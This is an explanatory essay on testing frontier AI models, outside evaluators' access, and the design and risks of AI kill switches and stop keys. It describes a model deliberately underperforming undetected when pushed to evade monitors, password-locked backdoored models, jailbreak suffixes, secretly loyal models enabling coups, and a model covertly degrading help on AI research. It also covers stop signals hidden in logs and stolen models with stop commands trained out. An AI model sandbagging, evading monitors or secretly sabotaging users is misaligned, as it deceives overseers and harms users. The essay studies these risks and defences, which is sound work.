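Earlier in the year, Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to partners in critical industries because of the cybersecurity risk. The UK AI Security Institute tested it too, on 95 hacking challenges. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview passed 68.6% of the hardest group of challenges and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4%, a difference within the margin of error. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish.

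The institute's scores support Anthropic's reason for the restriction, but Anthropic made the decision, and the institute had no power to impose it. The restriction also covered only one company's model. By early May, another company had a model with about the same ability, so holding back Mythos Preview could give defenders some time but couldn't stop the ability from becoming available elsewhere.

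The link between test and restriction is much clearer for Astra. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from a few days of internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out a Critical rating. The next day it announced that it was pausing internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. It later delayed parts of the model's development and release, and at first allowed only a small group of testers to use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

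OpenAI had also paused some training that summer, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It did so because of an accident, the intrusion at Hugging Face, rather than test scores. Astra had played no part in the intrusion. Outside testing was consistent with OpenAI's own results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which describes work the security company Irregular did with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

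The UK institute's most dramatic result came later but had less effect. It came from Zero Energy, a test network that imitates a well-defended company. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that, unlike the institute's earlier networks, this one had no deliberate weak path for models to find. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs that finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

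The institute published these results on 1 December. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical three months earlier and gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating at its launch in mid-November. The published results therefore supported existing ratings, although OpenAI may have known the outcome for GPT-6.2 Astra before launch, because the institute tested a pre-release copy from 10 to 13 November. The results' clearest effect was to prompt Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to tell organisations to reassess their defences. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do.

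### Abilities that a model hides

A test can justify a restriction only if it brings out the dangerous ability. A model might perform badly because nobody has found the right prompt, because its developer wants to mislead an inspector, or because the model is holding back. Evaluators rarely know what a model is capable of, so they can't easily check whether their methods have missed an ability.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created models whose hidden abilities they knew. They trained language models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the poor answers of a weaker model, which in most of the tests had 1 billion parameters. This password lock is a kind of backdoor, with the password as its trigger. The hidden abilities included writing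 code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code and answering multiple-choice questions.

The researchers then tried to recover the abilities without the password by fine-tuning the models on examples of good answers. For tasks that needed long answers, a single example often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked them with different passwords.

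This is encouraging for evaluators but bad news for a developer who hopes to release an open-weight model with its dangerous abilities locked behind a password. Anyone with the weights and a few good examples could probably unlock those abilities without the password.

Recovery was less reliable when the researchers had no good examples. Fine-tuning on a mediocre model's outputs restored only part of the locked model's performance, however many examples they used. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the locked model produced many answers and a program rewarded the correct ones. This recovered most of the ability to write code and explain errors. It worked less well for mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so weak that there were few correct answers to reward. When the locked model gave random output, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

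Evaluators of the most advanced models may face the same difficulty, since nobody can write a good example of something that no person or earlier model can do. The locks in the experiment may also have been unusually easy to open. In a small-scale test, models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned it later. Greenblatt and colleagues add that a developer who wanted to deceive auditors could make fine-tuning fail by combining a lock with the "self-destructing" training that Henderson and colleagues proposed.

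### What 3,000 failed attacks prove

Suppose that testers choose 3,000 attacks at random from some large collection and none of them works. If the true success rate for attacks in the collection were 0.1%, the chance of seeing 3,000 failures in a row would be

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

If attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, testers would have only about a 5% chance of seeing 3,000 failures in a row, and a higher success rate would make such a run even less likely. Testers who see 3,000 straight failures can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is no higher than about 0.1%. When every attempt fails, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.01% would take 30,000 straight failures.

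A limit of 0.1% still allows up to about 1,000 successes in a million such attempts, which a popular service might receive. Gathering strong evidence of danger takes far fewer runs. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, which implies with the same confidence that its true success rate under the conditions of that test is above about 78%.

The larger problem is that the calculation covers only attacks chosen in the same way as the testers' own. For example, a model might obey any request containing one particular phrase out of a million possible phrases. Testers who tried 3,000 of the phrases at random would have a 99.7% chance of missing it. Their limit of 0.1% would be correct for random phrases, whose true success rate is one in a million, but an attacker who learned the phrase would succeed every time.

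The Go program KataGo provides a real example. The original ring adversary lost 50 straight games to the retrained KataGo, which by the same calculation put an upper limit of about 5.8% on the adversary's chance of winning a game. After further training, it won 47% of games. The limit was valid only for the adversary as it was before that training.

A developer can learn more by giving skilled attackers time to study the finished safeguards and revise their methods, as Nasr and colleagues did. But if those attackers fail, no formula gives the probability that the next attacker will succeed, because the next one may be more skilled or have a new idea. The developer can report only how much expertise, time and money the attackers used without breaking the model.

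### Models that recognise a test

A calculation like this also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test might behave unusually well or hide an ability that would lead to a restriction.

OpenAI's tests of Astra illustrate the difficulty. After the July intrusion, the company set traps to see whether a model given a very hard task would break into the surrounding systems instead of solving it. In one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to break in during 56% of tests, but Astra never did. OpenAI presents this as a sign that Astra respects limits better, and it may be right, but a model that had recognised the traps would have produced the same result.

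Evaluators can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is hiding an ability, but Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection. This shows that Astra can hide an ability when instructed, but not that it does so unprompted. Fine-tuning might still bring out a hidden ability, but Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments suggest that evaluators would need good examples or a model that sometimes got the answer right.

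In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) sees a wider problem with tests of whether models behave as their developers intend. It is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's behaviour or only taught it to score well on the tests. Researchers also have no settled way to measure the risk that an AI will escape human control. A threshold for that risk is therefore much harder to apply than one for hacking, where evaluators can at least see whether the model broke in.

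Evaluators can partly avoid these problems by studying how a model behaved during training and in its developer's everyday work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who tested only finished models could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face intrusion, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Outside evaluators need to work inside the company to study those earlier stages.

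### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Evaluators already had some of this access in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators more access, similar to what employees have.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team this access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can make them remove some sensitive information.

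The first large report from inside the company came three weeks later, and it shows how much that exception can matter. METR had spent eleven weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. Readers can therefore see METR's conclusions but can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

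Gyges (2026) argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR was too small and too close to the industry for the job. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. The November reports answer part of Gyges's criticism, since METR disclosed the redactions and openly questioned Anthropic's judgement about its early-warning threshold, but they don't answer the objection about authority.

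OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the company's control over them (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which are only some of Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz approves of the choice of assessors but thinks they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

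Transluce agrees that its access is not like an employee's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that begins in early December. Its staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends, though it doesn't pay them. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious gap because an unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

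Evaluators can reveal a danger without being able to make anyone act on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Transluce's complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members have some authority over OpenAI. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee, but the terms Transluce describes give it no power to hold back a release.

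## Who would hold the means of attack, and who could misuse it?

An evaluator who finds a reliable way to make a model fail has to decide whom to tell. A developer who hears about the weakness will probably try to repair it, and if the repair works, nobody can use the weakness to stop the model. If the evaluator keeps it secret, it can still be used in an emergency, but a criminal or a foreign government may find it too. Intelligence agencies have faced the same choice about flaws in ordinary software for decades.

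### Keep a weakness or repair it?

The US government uses its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017, to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret. An agency that discovers a flaw unknown to the maker submits it to a board with members from ten departments and agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the CIA and the Commerce Department. The board considers how many people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and whether a repair would reach most users. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value to spies and police. The charter favours telling the maker, and if the board keeps a flaw secret, it has to reconsider that decision each year.

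Keeping a software flaw secret can lead to serious harm if the tool that exploits it is stolen. According to press accounts, the NSA had used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years when someone stole its tool for exploiting it. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. In May, the WannaCry attack used the stolen tool on machines that lacked the patch and disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts. WannaCry checked a web address before running, which acted as an accidental kill switch. A researcher stopped most of its spread by registering the address, but versions without the check appeared within days.

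Other people may also find a secret flaw for themselves. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied about 200 such flaws and estimated that outsiders discover 5.7% of them in a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, put the figure at 15% or more. At those rates, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within five years is

$$1 - 0.943^5 \approx 25\% \quad \text{or} \quad 1 - 0.85^5 \approx 56\%$$

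Both estimates are older than models that can find software flaws without human help, so secrets probably don't last as long now.

A similar board for AI models would face new problems. One maker can usually repair a software flaw, but models from different companies can share a weakness. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues computed jailbreak suffixes on open-weight models and tried them on commercial ones. The suffixes worked up to 87.9% of the time on GPT-3.5 but only 2.1% on Claude 2. Warning only one company would leave the others exposed, but the board could not warn them all, including foreign rivals, and still keep the weakness secret. Nobody could repair the copies of open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

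Repairs to models are also less complete than repairs to software. KataGo's developers trained it against the ring attack, but new versions of the attack still beat it. Telling a developer about a model's weakness may therefore give up less control than it would with software, but it also protects the public less.

A stop signal on a web page is public from its first use, unlike a software flaw, which spies can use quietly for years. A government that kept such a signal in reserve might get only one good use out of it, and would leave every legitimate user of the model exposed until then. This is worth doing only against a model that could do enormous harm.

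A planted stop command that works only with a signed order avoids much of the dilemma, because the developer can repair every accidental weakness and still keep the command. But someone then has to hold the signing key, and governments have tried something similar before.

### What happened to the Clipper chip

In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting police listen in with a warrant. Each chip had its own secret key. The government split a copy of this key between two agencies so that neither could use it alone, an arrangement called key escrow. With each call, the chip sent a block of data that identified the chip and contained an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Police with a warrant could collect both halves of the chip's key, use them to decrypt the call's key, and then decrypt the call.

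CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that a mandatory shutdown power is another deliberate vulnerability that criminals will exploit. It cites a flaw discovered in 1994 as a case of outsiders exploiting the backdoor, but the flaw that the cryptographer Matt Blaze published that year let the chip's users make encrypted calls that police couldn't unlock. The receiving chip used a code only 16 bits long, with 65,536 possible values, to check the block of data that police needed to unlock a call. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took a little over 40 minutes on average.

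Blaze's result applies more closely to stop commands than the article's warning does. People with something to hide could get around the Clipper system, while honest users still bore the risk that someone would steal the keys. Similarly, a thief could train the stop command out of a stolen model, while honest customers would still bear the risk that someone would steal the command.

In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Abelson, Anderson and 13 other security experts opposed a later round of proposals for government access to encrypted messages. They argued that such access makes systems more complicated and therefore easier to attack, and that a store of keys attracts the most capable attackers. They also asked which governments would get access, since a company that grants it to the US government will face the same demand from China. In one of their examples, intruders took over the wiretapping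 features built into a Greek mobile network's equipment and listened to about 100 senior officials for ten months in 2004 and 2005.

All of these objections apply to stop keys, as does a later case involving the network equipment maker Juniper. Its products used a random number generator that many cryptographers suspected of containing an NSA backdoor, because whoever chose one of its constants could have kept a matching secret. In 2012, intruders replaced the constant in Juniper's software with their own. An intruder who could edit a model's weights might likewise replace the developer's public key and leave the rest of the stop mechanism in place, so that the model would obey only the intruder's stop commands.

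### The seeds that nobody explained

Even an honest key holder can lose people's trust. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects data using the arithmetic of a particular curve, and a curve might have a weakness known to only a few people. In a standard adopted in 2000, the US government recommended curves that the NSA had generated by putting long "seed" numbers through a scrambling function. The scrambling prevented anyone from choosing a curve directly. But if the NSA had known that one curve in a million was weak, it could have found a weak curve by trying about a million seeds.

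The NSA did not explain where the seeds came from, and some people suspected a backdoor for more than two decades. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* announced that one of the company's internal models had found the answer in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result. This finding makes a backdoor much less plausible, and the NSA could have prevented the dispute by publishing its method at the start.

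A developer could publish the public key of a stop command and explain how the command works, but proving that the model contained no other hidden command would be harder. A backdoored classifier can be indistinguishable from a robust one, according to the abstract of Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper, reproduced in Schneier's *Undetectable Backdoors in Machine-Learning Models* (2022). The hidden checker that Kalavasis and colleagues designed for language models is still impractical, but ordinary testing can't rule out even a simpler second trigger.

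The comparison with key escrow fails when it comes to the effects of a leak. CyberScoop concedes that the Clipper chip endangered confidentiality, while a shutdown power endangers availability. Someone who steals an escrow key can read recorded messages without anyone noticing, and nobody can make them secret again. Misuse of a stop key causes an outage, which people will probably notice and can often reverse. Police would also want to use escrow keys constantly, whereas a stop key could stay in a vault for years. Despite these advantages, an outage could still harm a patient whose treatment depended on the system.

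The article's argument is stronger against planted stop commands than against the bill itself, which doesn't require a trigger inside a model.

### Ways to misuse a stop command

A criminal with a hospital's stop key could halt the software that sorts emergency patients and demand payment to leave it alone. An enemy could wait until a war began and then halt the models a country used to detect missiles or defend its networks. If many organisations ran copies of one model with the same public key, a single stolen key could stop them all.

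Some attackers would halt a model so they could attack something else. Hugging Face used one language model to detect the July intrusion and another to investigate it. An intruder who could stop both models would have had far longer to work unseen. An attacker could also use a stop signal this way, without needing a key, by hiding it in the files or logs that a defender's model reads.

The developer can misuse the same technical access more subtly. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes "secret loyalties", in which a model appears to serve its users or the law but works for one person or a small group. Coups have historically needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. If AI systems took over their work, a company executive or a head of government might be able to seize power without them. A secretly loyal model could behave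 normally in tests and act on its loyalty when an opportunity came. If it helped to train later models, it could pass its loyalty on to them.

A secret loyalty is much harder to plant than a command to stop, because the model has to pursue someone's interests in situations nobody prepared it for. But planting either one requires control of the training data or the weights, and both give a model behaviour that most of its users can't see. A company that plants approved triggers would have staff with the right skills and an innocent explanation for any trigger an auditor found. Stop keys could also help a coup directly, since plotters who held them could halt the systems of military units that stayed loyal to the government. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models for hidden loyalties and protecting training against a company's own senior staff.

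### Anthropic's hidden limits

In June 2026, users learned from the documentation for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that the system would identify requests about developing the most advanced language models and make its help less effective without telling the user. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologised after an outcry and made the limits visible. Flagged requests would now go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and users would see this each time.

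Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand people probing it. A hidden one could be narrower, affect fewer innocent requests and be ready sooner. Developers of secret stop commands could give the same reasons, but Anthropic now calls its choice to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff".

The reasons were sensible, but they left out the harm to everyone else. A user who gets a poor answer from a model with hidden limits can't tell whether the limits or an ordinary mistake caused it. A researcher comparing training methods might discard a good idea because hidden limits made the code worse. Some people were also angry about the restriction itself, which Willison wanted Anthropic to drop altogether. The episode doesn't show how many customers lost trust, but Anthropic gave way within days.

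Cryptographers have had a rule since 1883 that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. Anthropic's hidden limits broke this rule because they depended on people not knowing when they applied. A stop command that requires a signed order could follow the rule. Customers could know that the command existed, what it did and who could use it, and decide whether to buy the model on those terms.

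### Who should give the order?

On 12 June, the day after Willison's post, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreigners' access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. There were no agreed rules for such a shutdown. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

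The order came after a tester, reportedly Amazon, demonstrated a jailbreak on Fable. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those models. Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible but criticises the order for relying on disputed facts and no published standard.

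Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, after an 18-day shutdown. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) blames the shutdown on the lack of proportionate remedies and of a trusted process for judging a model's risks. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, says the shutdown also hurt people who were using the models to defend computers. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that every model has vulnerabilities and asks whether any new vulnerability would now justify a shutdown.

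In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) find the same gaps in the kill switch proposals before lawmakers. They think it is dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. They also describe strong public concern, with half of US adults saying AI development should pause.

Supporters of the House bill can reply that it would replace improvised orders with a written procedure. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult two other senior officials before ordering a shutdown (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). But the president can dismiss all three at will, so consultation would do little to restrain a president who wanted to punish a company.

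Lieu asks companies whether they would prefer one federal rule or 50 state ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He opposes federal standards that would stop states from going further. If several states gained shutdown powers, a company might face conflicting orders, and any one state could interrupt a service that all the others use.

Some campaigners want more people to hold switches. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* argues that a developer who notices a danger in a competitor's system might need days to reach the right people, and that a regulator might have to stop several companies at once. It proposes switches for companies and governments, and suggests an international one could follow. This would make a shutdown quicker in a real emergency, but each new holder is another person who could be bribed, threatened or deceived.

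Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a middle position. Days before the June order, he argued that governments should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. Different people would then judge the evidence and give the order. This would work best for blocking a model's release, when assessors have weeks to decide, and less well for stopping an agent that is already attacking a hospital.

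In Britain, Labour MP *Alex Sobel's amendment* to a cybersecurity bill would have allowed regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them during an emergency. According to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers and called them a "vital safety net". Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the government had rejected calls for a kill switch by mid-September.

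CyberScoop also objects that foreign governments won't want to run American agents that Washington can switch off. The June order made that worry more credible, because customers abroad lost a service that was lawful where they lived.

### Safeguards for the people who hold the keys

Splitting the key would stop any one person from using it alone. The stop order described earlier used the private key 7 to give order number 5 the signature 14. The developer could instead give one person the number 3 and another the number 4, which add up to 7. Each raises 5 to the power of their own number and takes the remainder after dividing by 33:

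$$5^3 \bmod 33 = 26 \qquad 5^4 \bmod 33 = 31$$

Multiplying the results gives 806, which leaves a remainder of 14, the same signature as before. The two people never had to combine their parts, so neither learned the whole key. The Clipper scheme lacked this protection, because police had to reassemble a chip's key to use it.

More elaborate methods let any three people out of five sign. Suppose each has a 90% chance of being reachable within the hour and a 2% chance of being corrupt or having lost their part to a thief. At least three will be reachable about 99% of the time, compared with 59% for all five. The chance that at least three are compromised is about 1 in 13,000, compared with a 9.6% chance that at least one is, which would be enough for misuse if each could sign alone.

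These figures hold only if the five people are independent. If they all work for one government, a single order could produce three signatures. A better group might include the developer, a regulator, a judge and someone chosen by the customers. A group drawn from rival countries would be harder for any one party to control, but it might fail to agree during an attack. In 2024, *Slashdot* reported a related proposal that would require several parties to approve risky training runs before they could go ahead at scale.

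A signature proves only that someone used the key, so an unlawful order could still carry a valid one. A public log would make secret use harder. The model could require a second signature from the log's operator, who would sign only after publishing the order. This could work even on a stolen copy, because the model would need only the operator's public key to check the second signature. However, the operator could block a genuine order, and publication might warn the target.

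Narrow orders limit the damage from a mistake. Different customers could have different keys, and an order could disable one tool instead of the whole model. But a narrow order is useful only if the company can carry it out, which Anthropic could not do in June.

Drills can reveal such problems before an emergency. The British amendment proposed emergency exercises for data-centre operators, according to TechRound. A hospital could use one to find out whether its staff can work without the model. If a stop command uses a fixed phrase, each drill could expose the phrase, but a signed order with an expiry date would be safe to rehearse.

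The British proposal would also have given operators notice wherever possible and a right to challenge an order in the High Court. Court review is most useful when an order lasts for weeks, as the June order did. It can't undo harm already done by a short outage. A compromise would let officials act at once but make the order lapse unless a judge confirmed it within days. American law similarly lets the government begin an emergency intelligence wiretap at once but requires it to apply to a court within seven days.

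None of this restrains the use of stop signals. A signal has no key, so anyone who reads it can copy it and use it without a second signature. Once a signal becomes a nuisance, the developer therefore has little choice but to repair the weakness, as Anthropic did with its test string.

### What should researchers publish?

Publishing an attack lets other people check it and build defences, but it also gives criminals instructions. Openness about defences helps too. Nasr and colleagues needed the inventors' public descriptions of 12 defences to show that they were far weaker than they had seemed. Security researchers often compromise by warning the maker privately and publishing after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. Before publishing their suffixes, Zou and colleagues warned the companies whose models they had attacked, but as with other shared weaknesses, the warning did not guarantee a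 repair.

Lee and colleagues released KILLBENCH because governments have begun to call for kill switches, and they argue that without a way to measure whether the switches work, rules requiring them would be unenforceable and give a false sense of safety. They judge that the benchmark helps defenders a lot and adds little to the jailbreaks that attackers can already find. They also confined the harmful tasks to imitation websites with invented data.

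That defence is convincing for jailbreaks but less so for the stop signals. The handwritten order stopped nearly all harmless tasks too, so anyone who copied it could disrupt ordinary people's assistants. Criminals could also train or instruct their agents to ignore the published signals. Researchers could reduce both risks by publishing their methods and results in full but giving the exact wording only to people who need to test it. That would make the work harder for other researchers to check, and anyone could still try to write their own signal.

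Whether to publish also depends on which side has to act first. Anthropic, which took part in the 250-document poisoning experiment, argued that publication favoured defenders because an attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the developer inspects the data and the model. With stop signals, the defender has to commit first, so the same argument counts against publishing them.

Cryptography offers two recent examples of how to decide whether to publish an attack. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks in detail. One weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them did the public little harm. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing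 was ideal because the world was still choosing its next generation of cryptography and could learn which schemes to trust.

In the second, harder case, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government, consulted it about what to disclose, and decided to withhold their methods and exact timelines. They restricted access to the findings and promised safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop similar attacks.

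Withholding the methods makes sense here because people can protect themselves without knowing how the attacks work, by switching to the newer post-quantum standards, which don't share the weaknesses. The companies plan to switch their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027. Secrecy will help only until someone else makes the same discovery, and two companies have already found weaknesses within months of each other.

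The secrecy also had drawbacks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that markets fell into confusion during a week of conflicting warnings. Outsiders also can't check the companies' assurance that the public faces no immediate threat. Governments can reduce this problem by letting another expert body examine the evidence. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid after a briefing from the United States.

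A researcher who found a weakness shared by many AI models could follow only part of the same plan. They could warn developers and governments privately and tell the public that a danger exists. But customers may have no safer kind of model to switch to, and a hospital running an open-weight model might have no one to send it a fix.
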